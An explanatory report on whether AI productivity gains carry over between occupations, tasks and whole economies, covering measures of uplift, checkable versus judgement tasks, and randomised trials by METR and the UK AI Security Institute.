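# Whether AI productivity gains transfer across occupations and tasks

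## The question and its three parts

Generative AI, meaning programs that write text and code on request, lets some workers do some tasks much faster. Economists and AI forecasters ask how far these gains transfer between occupations, between kinds of task, and from single tasks to the output of firms and whole economies. The subject spans labour economics, which has long studied how machines change jobs, and machine learning, where researchers ask what a model can do after training on a given kind of problem. People in the two fields use "transfer" to mean different things, and arguably some of the disagreement about how fast AI is moving comes from mixing up the two meanings.

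Two estimates published on 5 November 2026 are far apart. One is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and that much of the acceleration came from AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives a much smaller figure. UK firms told the Bank that AI had raised their productivity, meaning output per worker, by around 0.5% over three years, which the Bank works out at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Heaton (2026) calculates in *Half a per cent in three years* that a team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago now handles about one more because of AI.

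The estimates measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. METR compared the pace at which one company's models improve with the pace a year before, while the Bank asked businesses how much more their staff get done. US Federal Reserve economists describe a similar situation in the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effect of AI on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far, but write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development. The question is how AI can have a large effect in one area and, so far, only a small effect on the economy as a whole.

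### Tasks, occupations and uplift

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as writing a memo or fixing a bug. An occupation is a kind of job, which economists treat as a bundle of tasks that each take a share of working time. A lawyer drafts contracts, searches case law, advises clients and may appear in court. A software engineer writes code, reviews other people's code and attends meetings. The usual catalogue of these bundles is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.

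Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a person gets done, so 1.5x means 50% more work in the same time. It is easily confused with time saved. Economists at the European Central Bank, who survey about 20,000 people in 11 countries, found that AI users save a median of three hours a week, nearly 8% of their working time, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). Work that once took these users 100 hours now takes about 92, so if they fill the saved hours with more of the same work, their uplift is about 1.09x. If they spend those hours on something else, the uplift may be larger or smaller, and we can't tell which from the survey answer alone.

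The uplift on a task is also usually larger than the uplift on the occupation that contains it. Suppose AI doubles the speed at which a lawyer drafts contracts, and drafting takes a fifth of the lawyer's week. The lawyer saves a tenth of the week, so the uplift on the whole job is 1/0.9, or about 1.11x.

Workers in the same occupation also differ in whether they use AI at all. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of US workers, by detailed occupation and task, and describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". People in many occupations use generative AI, but within most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers do. An occupation's average productivity gain therefore includes both people who may have gained a good deal and people who have not used the technology.

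### Tasks that a computer can grade

A checkable task is one whose result a computer can grade quickly and reliably, such as code that comes with tests. A judgement task is one whose result only people can assess, or whose quality becomes clear only after a long time, such as advice to a client on whether to settle a lawsuit. Most occupations include both. An engineer can find out within seconds whether a new function passes its tests, but may need years to find out whether the design behind it was wise.

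The distinction matters because of how developers train their models. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of mostly human writing, which pulls it towards imitating what people have written. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. As the policy researcher Helen Toner describes it in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the developer gives the model a problem, the model generates a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, and a grader marks the answer. The training procedure then makes similar reasoning more likely in future if the answer was right, and less likely if it was wrong. This repeats with further attempts and problems until the model is very good at problems of that kind.

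How much a model can train depends heavily on how its attempts are graded. If people have to mark every attempt, the model gets only as many as the developer can pay for and wait for, and harder problems need more specialised markers. In mathematics, a program can check the numbers or verify a formal proof, and in coding it can run tests or time the software to see whether it has become faster. Once grading is automatic, the main limit on how long training can continue is computing power, which the large AI companies can buy. Toner thinks this is the main reason developers have concentrated on mathematics and code, although it also helped that coding tools sell well and that the companies employ many programmers.

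It would be natural to assume that checkable tasks are simply those with a right answer. Toner has a counterexample on each side. Whether a certain reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. A poem written to a set of formal constraints has no single right version, and yet checking that it meets the constraints is easy. (Whether it is any good as a poem is another matter, and there the reader is back with judgement.)

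The boundary between checkable tasks and judgement tasks can also move. Developers increasingly try language models as graders. A model will grade almost anything, including a legal analysis, but its grades may not match an experienced lawyer's opinion of the work. Still, people often recognise good work they could not have produced themselves, as managers do, so a model might grade legal analysis better than it writes it. Toner treats this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each type of problem. Calling something a judgement task therefore describes how well anyone can grade it at present, and better graders could make some of these tasks checkable.

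### Three meanings of transfer

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software engineering at 718 firms, some of which took up AI coding tools earlier than others. Where firms adopted AI agents, which carry out long tasks semi-autonomously, the number of lines of code that engineers added rose by 30%. Someone who asks what that figure implies for a law firm could be asking any of three questions.

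**Transfer of effects** means that a productivity effect measured in one occupation or task holds in another. The question here is whether lawyers with comparable tools would also get about 30% more done. One reason for doubt is that their work differs in ways that may affect how much AI helps. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) sort tasks by how much knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how far the task depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. They class a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of the four. Fixing a small, well-described bug would probably count as simple, and negotiating a merger as complex. Over 70% of the experiments in their review used simple, well-defined tasks, so they are a weak basis for predicting the gain on a merger. The European Central Bank's survey gives another reason for doubt. Users reported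 their biggest gains in programming, data analysis and automating repetitive tasks, and more modest ones in searching for information and drafting text, which fill much of a lawyer's day.

**Transfer of ability** means that a model trained to do better on one kind of task also does better on other kinds. For example, a model given more training on code might write a better legal memo, even if nobody trained it on law. This is plausible because, as Toner observes, reasoning models seem to have picked up some general habits from mathematics and code, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or breaking a problem into parts and solving each in turn. A legal argument requires both habits, but it also requires skills that no software test rewards, such as sensing which argument a particular judge will take seriously. Toner adds that researchers have no principled way to predict how well a model's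 performance on one task will carry over to another, so testing is the only way to find out.

**Pass-through** is the share of a gain on tasks that shows up in the output of a job, a firm or an economy. If the lawyers draft faster, the firm does not necessarily close more cases, because a partner still has to read the drafts, the client still has to reply, and the court's schedule stays the same. Chen and Stratton found a similar pattern in software. Lines of code rose by 30%, but they detected no significant rise in the work that firms finished and put into use, and their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. By those estimates, at most about two-fifths of the gain passed through. Code review was the bottleneck, because reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

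Gains do not always disappear in this way. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied small firms on a Chinese e-commerce platform that had built AI into its sellers' software, and found that adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%. This may be partly because a small online shop has fewer people waiting on one another than a software company does.

For the law firm, almost any combination of answers is possible. Lawyers might gain as much as programmers without any transfer of ability, because a developer had trained its model directly on legal work. A rise in lawyers' productivity therefore does not establish that coding ability generalises. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an ability transferred or was trained directly. Toner's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes up the results, which OpenAI says it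 trained with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner could not determine whether it became good because OpenAI found a way to grade web research automatically and at scale, or because a model already strong in mathematics and code needed only a little extra training. A model might also become excellent at legal analysis while lawyers gain nothing from it, for instance because confidentiality rules prevent them from using it. So flat productivity figures do not establish that the models are bad at law.

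### Why forecasters care

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work, so a system that surpassed everyone in mathematics and programming but was mediocre at running a company or a court case would not qualify.

There is little reason to expect AI progress to stop at the human level on tasks whose results can be checked. Toner gives the example of AlphaZero, which far surpassed the best human Go players by playing against itself, without copying human play. Mathematics has moved some way in the same direction. Carollo and colleagues include AI's work on the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, among their examples of AI speeding up research.

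The argument for a short path to superintelligence is that if AI speeds up the work of improving AI, the improved AI can speed it up further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Chan and Huamani report that METR qualified its own finding, cautioning that the acceleration might be limited to "well-specified tasks" that a computer or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. AI research includes plenty of both. Running an experiment and fixing its code can often be checked, while deciding which experiment should get scarce computing power is largely a matter of judgement.

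If the gains stay in code and mathematics, progress may stall on tasks that require judgement, in AI research as well as in law or management. Toner identifies two uncertainties: how many other areas developers will learn to grade automatically, and how far improvement in the graded areas will carry over to the rest. Toner thinks at least one of these has to go well for the developers if AI is to keep advancing rapidly.

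Economic statistics alone are not enough to answer the question. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity at their own firms over three years. These executives used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Such weak results could mean either that AI cannot do most of the work or that people have barely begun to use it.

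### The order of the work

Replacing such guesses with measurements takes a fairly long series of steps, most of which use results from earlier ones.

1. Choose a measure. Time saved, items finished and the value of the work can give different numbers for the same worker. Had Chen and Stratton stopped at lines of code, they would have reported a gain of 30% and missed how little of it reached finished software.
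2. Estimate a gain, by comparing what people do with AI to what the same or similar people would have done without it.
3. Compare occupations, to see whether the gain for programmers predicts the gain for lawyers, and which features of the tasks account for the difference.
4. Test the models alone on work from many occupations. With no worker in between, the result depends on what the model can do and no longer on how well people use it.
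5. Test transfer of ability, by training a model on one kind of task and measuring it on kinds that the training left out.
6. Add up. This means weighting each gain by the task's share of working time, counting the workers who do not use AI, and allowing for bottlenecks such as review.
7. Apply the result to AI research, which is itself a bundle of tasks. Here one has to keep the uplift of a single researcher apart from the research speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so a researcher who works twice as fast does not make progress twice as fast.
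8. Draw the forecast, and work out how far it would shift if gains on judgement tasks turned out much smaller than gains on checkable ones.

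## Choosing what to count as a gain

AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, so people who start using it tend to change how they spend the day. An engineer with a fast coding tool may write more code and fewer documents, and may take on projects that would not have been worth doing a year earlier. The measured gain then depends on whether one times the tasks people did before they had AI or the tasks they do with it. For this reason, METR separates three measures in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a note from May 2026.

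Uplift on old tasks is the factor by which AI shortens the work a person did on a typical day before AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same factor for the work the person does on a typical day once AI is available, including tasks done without AI. Uplift in value is the factor by which AI raises the value of a day's work when the person is free to rearrange the day.

Employers and forecasters usually want to know the uplift in value, which is the hardest of the three to observe. The other two require only measurements of how long tasks take. Under assumptions discussed below, uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks.

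### Documents and pull requests

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting). Each document or pull request takes an hour, and before AI the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

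The old day's work took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%.

Calculating the value requires an assumption about how much documents and pull requests are worth together. METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root. Under that rule, a day with no documents is worth nothing, however much code it contains, and the best plan is always to spend half the day on each kind of work. When one of the two counts doubles from 4 to 8, value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or 41%.

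The differences between the three figures grow quickly as the speed-up increases. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one. Half a day on documents and half a day on pull requests used to produce four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and now produces four of each.

| Measure | Pull requests 2x faster | Pull requests 5x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 / 6 = +33% | 8 / 4.8 = +67% |
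| Uplift in value | 5.66 / 4 = +41% | 4 / 1.79 = +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 / 8 = +50% | 24 / 8 = +200% |

### Why value lies in between

When AI doubles the speed of pull requests, the engineer could finish the old day's work in six hours and use the other two for more of the same mix. The day's output would then be 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 33% more than before. But because pull requests now take less time, the engineer does better by shifting the mix towards them. Uplift on old tasks doesn't include this extra gain.

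Uplift on new tasks, by contrast, overstates the gain. Four documents and eight pull requests would take twelve hours without AI, which is 50% more than the eight hours worked. But an engineer without AI would choose a different mix. Producing 5.66 of each would be worth just as much and take 11.3 hours, so the gain is only 41%.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general version. A person has a fixed number of hours and chooses how many of each task to complete so as to maximise value, u. Write t for the hours that each task takes before AI and t′ for the hours it takes afterwards, and write x and x′ for the numbers of each task that the person completes before and after. Summing over all tasks:

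- uplift on old tasks = Σ t x / Σ t′ x
- uplift on new tasks = Σ t x′ / Σ t′ x′
- uplift in value = u(x′) / u(x)

The ranking holds if doing twice as many of every task doubles the value. With AI, the person has time to do the old mix, x, scaled up by the uplift on old tasks. They choose the new mix, x′, instead, so x′ must be worth at least as much as the scaled-up old mix. Without AI, they had time to do x′ scaled down by the uplift on new tasks, but they chose x, so x must have been worth at least as much as the scaled-down new mix.

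Measuring the cost of living raises the same problem, with prices in place of hours per task and a budget in place of the working day. Tracking the cost of last year's shopping basket overstates the rise in the cost of living, because shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap, while tracking this year's basket understates it. METR traces its inequalities to A. A. Konüs, who showed in 1924 that the true index lies between these two measures.

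*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which someone invents a way to turn lead into gold and the price of gold falls by 99%. People spent almost nothing on gold before, so judging by their old purchases, they have gained almost nothing. Suppose they now spend 1% of their income on things made of gold. Those things would have cost a whole year's income at the old price, so judging by their new purchases, they have become about twice as rich. The true gain depends on how much better gold is than the steel or bronze they would otherwise have used.

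### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task people do only because AI has made it easy. Cunningham suggests that AI mostly makes new tasks worth doing, as if the price of a Cadillac had fallen to that of a Toyota while other cars' prices stayed the same. Someone who would otherwise have bought the Toyota is better off, but by less than the original price difference between the two cars.

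*Formal Uplift*, by Cunningham and Whitfill, describes how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a new model could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill still regard the gain in value as modest, because someone who built almost no apps before evidently did not think them worth months of effort. Earlier, slower AI tools had not persuaded the author to build them either, which lowers the plausible value further. Suppose an app takes 100 hours by hand, ten with last year's tool and one with this year's. A person who passed it up at ten hours and builds it at one thinks it worth between one and ten hours, so the gain is at most nine hours. The calculation of uplift on new tasks treats the gain as 99 hours, the full time saved compared with building the app by hand.

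Records of AI use include many tasks that people would not have done without AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its staff generated in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the hours the staff actually spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true uplift. One staff member went through eight pull requests by hand and found that 3.5 were work they would not have done without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated hours. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which such work accounted for 27% of everything employees did with Claude.

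Transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours, working four times as fast as without it, and spends the other four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the uplift for the whole eight-hour day is 2.5x. That figure is still an uplift on new tasks, and the uplift in value is lower still if some of the coding was Cadillac work.

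Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the same warning about its own estimate of the engineering effort behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built it differently, so the hours they would have needed to reproduce the actual code are only an upper bound on the time saved. Surveys can have this problem too. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), scientists in the pilot estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. That is an uplift of nearly 2x on new tasks, but it doesn't measure how much more science they produced.

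METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers directly about value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The three questions included how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for speed. Value gains were smaller than speed gains, as the theory predicts, although METR had expected a wider gap. It had in mind cases like an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That alone gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x on the speed measure, though the website may add very little to the research.

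These questions are hard to answer, and respondents may slip back into thinking about speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore recommends surveying employees who understand exactly what each notion of uplift means, even if that makes the sample less representative. Cunningham suggests looking at people's choices as well as their opinions. Researchers could ask people which tasks they would do with and without AI. They could also add an artificial delay to the tool and watch which tasks people drop, since a task someone abandons over a five-minute wait was not worth much to them.

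Cadillac work can also go unnoticed within a single task category. Someone who used to write two careful memos a week may now write ten, most with little substance, and all of them would fall under the same O*NET task. METR gives this as one reason to think that the 17% rise in aggregate productivity estimated from Claude transcripts is too high.

### When the ranking fails

The ranking assumes that people divide their time to get the most value from it, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. Participants in METR's early-2025 study overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average, which is evidence against the second assumption.

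Such a mistake can reverse the order of the three measures. Suppose the engineer in the twofold example wrongly believes AI helps most with documents and moves two hours a day to writing them. They now finish six documents and four pull requests, which would take ten hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is therefore 10/8, or +25%, below the +33% for old tasks. The gain in value is the smallest of the three, from 4 to √(6 × 4) = 4.90, or +22%.

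People may also be maximising something other than output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey study, finds that most of the time AI saves goes to on-the-job leisure and changes in the mix of tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill's model can account for this because they define value as whatever the person is trying to maximise, and one version includes leisure. But the uplift in value then measures how much better off the worker is, and the employer may gain much less.

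Experiments add a further complication, because their tasks may match neither the old set of tasks nor the new one. In an update on a trial where developers bring their own tasks and do some of them without AI, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. The remaining tasks are probably a mixture of old and new, weighted towards those where AI helps less, so the result does not neatly match any of the three measures.

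### Choices the formulas leave open

All three formulas assume that AI doesn't change the quality of a finished task. In practice, AI may let people do the same work faster, or better work in the same time. One solution is to measure how long people take to reach a fixed level of quality. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This figure is relative to using Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. The method suits work whose quality can be measured by a single number, such as running time, but it doesn't suit work like a legal opinion. The alternative is to report time and quality separately. *Scaling Laws for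 Economic Productivity* (2025) does this for consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, and also reports earnings per minute. If pay depends on quality, earnings per minute combine time and quality, but whoever sets the pay decides how much quality counts relative to time.

Timing a task only up to the first draft leaves out the work of checking and correcting that draft. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists in the OpenAI pilot came back to clarify, check or revise the AI's output after about a third of requests. An entry in METR's *Notes* from March 2026 reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if a person reviews every output in GDPval, an OpenAI test built from professional work,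 review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6x. Even if the draft were instant, the review would take at least 28% as long as the original job.

A worker who checks AI output less will look more productive until the errors surface. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Lijo therefore wants every report of time saved to include the number of extra errors that get through and the correction time per error that would cancel out the saving. If AI saves 30 minutes on a brief and lets through one extra error in every ten briefs, it is worth using as long as an error takes less than 300 minutes to fix.

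The gain also depends on whose hours count. Suppose the engineer in the twofold example does the old day's work in six hours, but a colleague now needs nine hours instead of eight because AI-written code is harder to review. The engineer's uplift is 33%, but the pair's is about 7%, because they now do 16 hours of work in 15. Measuring the whole team accounts for the colleague's extra hour, but not for whether the team's work was worth doing. In *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) defines productivity in software as the value produced divided by the money spent, and stresses that delivery speed is only one component of it. By that definition, a team could deliver faster and still become less productive if its AI bill grew more than the value of its work.

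Finally, AI use can affect present output and later skill in opposite ways. METR points out that people sometimes spend time on a task for what they will learn from it. Someone in their first month with a new tool may therefore look slower than they will be in their sixth. Conversely, a junior engineer who leaves all the code to AI may finish more this year but in five years be unable to spot a bad design. A study of a few weeks would record a loss for the first person and a gain for the second. It helps to report how long people had been using the tool, which averaged seven months for coding agents in METR's survey of technical workers.

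### Comparing two occupations

Researchers comparing occupations should use the same measure for each and state which one it is. Suppose that programmers and lawyers, like the engineer in the fivefold example, spend half their time on tasks that AI has made five times faster. One researcher looks at what programmers now do in a day, estimates how long it would have taken without AI, and reports a gain of 200%. Another gives lawyers a typical day's work from before AI, times them doing it with AI, and reports a gain of 67%. The gain in value is 124% for both occupations, but the two reports make it look as though AI helps programmers three times as much as lawyers.

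Mixing measures can also hide a real difference. Suppose AI doubles the speed of half the programmers' work and triples the speed of half the lawyers' work. If we measure the programmers by uplift on new tasks and the lawyers by uplift on old tasks, both gains are 50%. Under METR's square-root rule, value rises by 41% for the programmers and 73% for the lawyers.

Where the data allow, it is safest to report uplift on both old and new tasks for each occupation, since the gain in value should lie between the two if people allocate their time well. In the last example, the range is 33% to 50% for programmers and 50% to 100% for lawyers, so the lawyers gained at least as much, however their tasks combine. With a fivefold speed-up, the range is 67% to 200%, so two occupations would have to differ a great deal for their ranges not to overlap.

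Directly comparing the value of different kinds of work, such as a pull request and a contract, requires a common unit. Cunningham and Whitfill's model uses hours. It divides the time a person would need without AI to produce work of equal value by the time the work takes with AI. METR's survey question about months is meant to estimate this ratio, and researchers could ask it of lawyers as easily as programmers.

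The other choices have to match as well, because small differences in definition can change the result even within a single dataset. Lijo reanalysed 246 tasks from METR's 2025 trial with software developers and found that AI had slowed the developers down by 19% or 24%, depending on the quantity estimated. A usable figure for an occupation therefore comes with a description such as "uplift on old tasks, per worker, at equal quality, with checking included, after six months of use".

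## Estimating a gain: trials, surveys and work records

When someone does a piece of work with AI, researchers can't observe how that person would have done it without AI, so they need something else to compare it with. Comparing AI users with colleagues who don't use AI can distort the estimate, because people who take up a new tool tend to differ from those who don't. They may be keener or already faster, or their work may suit the tool better. This distortion, known as selection bias, can affect every method of measuring the gain from AI, though not always in the same direction.

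### How a randomised trial works

A randomised trial deals with selection bias by assigning AI use at random. Suppose a law firm wants to know how much faster its lawyers draft contracts with AI. Before collecting any data, it should choose what will count as the result and publish that choice. If it records drafting time, length, client satisfaction and partners' grades, at least one may well improve by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends a single main outcome, or a composite with weights fixed in advance. The paper adapts its rules from medicine, economics and other fields with a long history of trials.

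The firm then lists the contracts for the trial before anyone knows which lawyers will get AI. If lawyers chose their contracts afterwards, those with AI might pick different ones, or split a large contract into three and appear to have finished more. The firm also collects background data before the assignment, such as each lawyer's experience with AI and speed on a practice contract, because the assignment could change the data.

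In a randomised trial, the firm can randomise either contracts or lawyers. If it randomises contracts, every lawyer does some with AI and some without, so differences in skill between lawyers largely cancel out and the trial needs fewer people. If it randomises lawyers, each lawyer works either with AI or without it throughout, which is closer to how people normally use a tool. If lawyers share drafts or prompts, colleagues who are supposed to work without AI may still benefit from it, so it is better to randomise whole teams.

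During the trial, the two groups should have the same templates, search tools and deadlines, so that only the AI differs. The firm logs who actually uses AI and keeps to one version of the model. It records the time spent on each contract, including checking and correction. It then removes names and other clues and shuffles the contracts, so that partners can grade them without knowing which lawyers had AI. Several partners grade a shared batch to see how far they agree. The lawyers will know whether they have AI, so part of any difference may come from enthusiasm for the tool or a wish to please the researchers.

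Some lawyers with access will never open the tool, and some without it will use a chatbot on their phones. The main analysis should still compare all lawyers by the group they were randomly assigned to, which statisticians call intention to treat. The lawyers who ignored the tool may be the ones it could not have helped, so dropping them would reintroduce selection bias. Suppose that drafting time is 14% lower in the group with access, and that 80% of that group used AI against 10% of the other. Use differs by 70 percentage points, so the saving for lawyers whose use depended on the assignment is about 14%/0.7 = 20%, provided that access affected drafting time only through use.

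The analysis should include people who leave partway through and contracts that nobody finishes. If the hardest contracts go unfinished mainly in the group without AI, the finished contracts will make working without AI look faster than it is. The firm should report how many people and contracts it lost from each group and check whether the result holds under extreme assumptions about the missing ones.

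Trials also have to be fairly large. In a new field, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and treating a novel finding as established only if p is below 0.005. By the usual formula, a trial needs roughly 170 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at that threshold. Testing whether the effect differs between two kinds of people takes about four times as many. A trial just large enough to show that AI helps lawyers is therefore much too small to show that it helps them less than programmers.

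### A trial meant to cover many occupations

One way to avoid the cost of a separate trial for every occupation is to test activities that many occupations share. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has piloted this approach alongside a new government unit on AI and work. The government set up the unit partly because existing evidence leaves many of the most important policy questions without clear answers, according to its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026).

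AISI's *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a trial with tasks based on O*NET, which groups the tasks of all its occupations into general work activities in four categories. AISI took the activity that occurs in the most occupations from each category and built one realistic task around it that needs no specialist knowledge. It randomly assigned the four tasks among 500 people recruited online, and randomly gave some of them a language model released in early 2025. An AI grader scored the answers against a rubric for each task, and people graded a subset as a check.

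Across the four tasks, people with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. AISI found no statistically significant difference in the time they took. The effects varied widely between tasks. The table below shows them alongside AISI's measure of agreement between human and AI graders, where 1 is perfect agreement. A dash means AISI found no significant effect.

| Activity | Quality | Time | Points per minute | Grader agreement |
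|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | – | – | 0.82 |
| Drafting and specifying technical devices and equipment | +23% | – | – | 0.92 |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | – | – | – | 0.69 |
| Interpreting the meaning of information for others | – | −42% | +102% | 0.84 |

Points per minute is the score divided by the time, so a 25% higher score and 61% more points per minute together imply that time fell by about 22%. AISI could not distinguish the change in time from zero, so much of the 61% gain comes from the least certain part of the data. The measure also counts a score of 10 after five minutes as equal to a score of 20 after ten, although few employers would accept two half-finished plans in place of a finished one.

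The planning task asked for forward-looking proposals, while the other three had closed-ended answers. AISI interprets the lack of a gain on planning as a sign that AI lags on open-ended work. That may be right, but human and AI graders also agreed least on planning, and noisy grades make a real gain harder to detect. With 500 people spread over four tasks and two groups, a moderate gain could easily have gone undetected.

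All four activities occur in each of the UK's 412 occupational groups, which is the design's main advantage. But tasks that anyone can do don't test the specialist knowledge that lawyers and engineers use for much of their day. AISI does not claim to know whether the gains would make whole occupations more productive, and is now adding more activities. To compare occupations, a researcher could recruit people from each and give them one shared task and one from their own job.

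### METR's developer trials

METR, by contrast, studied experts doing their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 software developers who had worked on the study's large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with models from Anthropic. METR paid them $150 an hour.

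The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Across the 246 tasks, those where they could use AI took 19% longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had therefore overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

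The forecasts also made the estimate more precise. Write T for the time a task took, F for the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A for a variable that is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. Becker and colleagues fitted

log T = α + β A + δ log F + ε

where β captures the effect of AI and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. A β of about 0.17 corresponds to tasks taking 19% longer. By bad luck, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, so a plain comparison of average times gives 34%. Because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, the equation can correct for difficulty without introducing a new bias.

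Becker and colleagues checked several possible errors that might explain this surprising result. Developers reported their own times, but times from screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown. The recordings showed only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 tasks. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. Some code never went through review, so its final correction time was missing. When the researchers filled these gaps with extreme values favouring one side or the other, the slowdown ranged only from 14% to 23%.

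The most likely explanation is that these developers had deep knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and often had to clean up the ones they kept. They could have stopped using it at any time, but they thought it was helping. The finding applies to experts working on large, mature projects with early-2025 tools, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other developers or later models.

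One participant told METR afterwards that they would probably not join another such trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI, a view that turned out to be common.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It cut the pay to $50 an hour. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR judged the data unreliable and said it would change the design.

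The study was missing the developers and tasks that AI could help most. More developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

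A made-up example shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a trial's estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, so all ten would take 62 hours with AI instead of 100, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six to the trial, the estimated saving is 10%. Randomising those six can't correct the underestimate, because the developer has already left out the other four.

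Two further problems probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, unaided work would look faster than it was. Developers who did something else while an AI agent worked on a task also found it hard to say how long that task had taken. Counting the whole wait would make work with AI look slower than it was.

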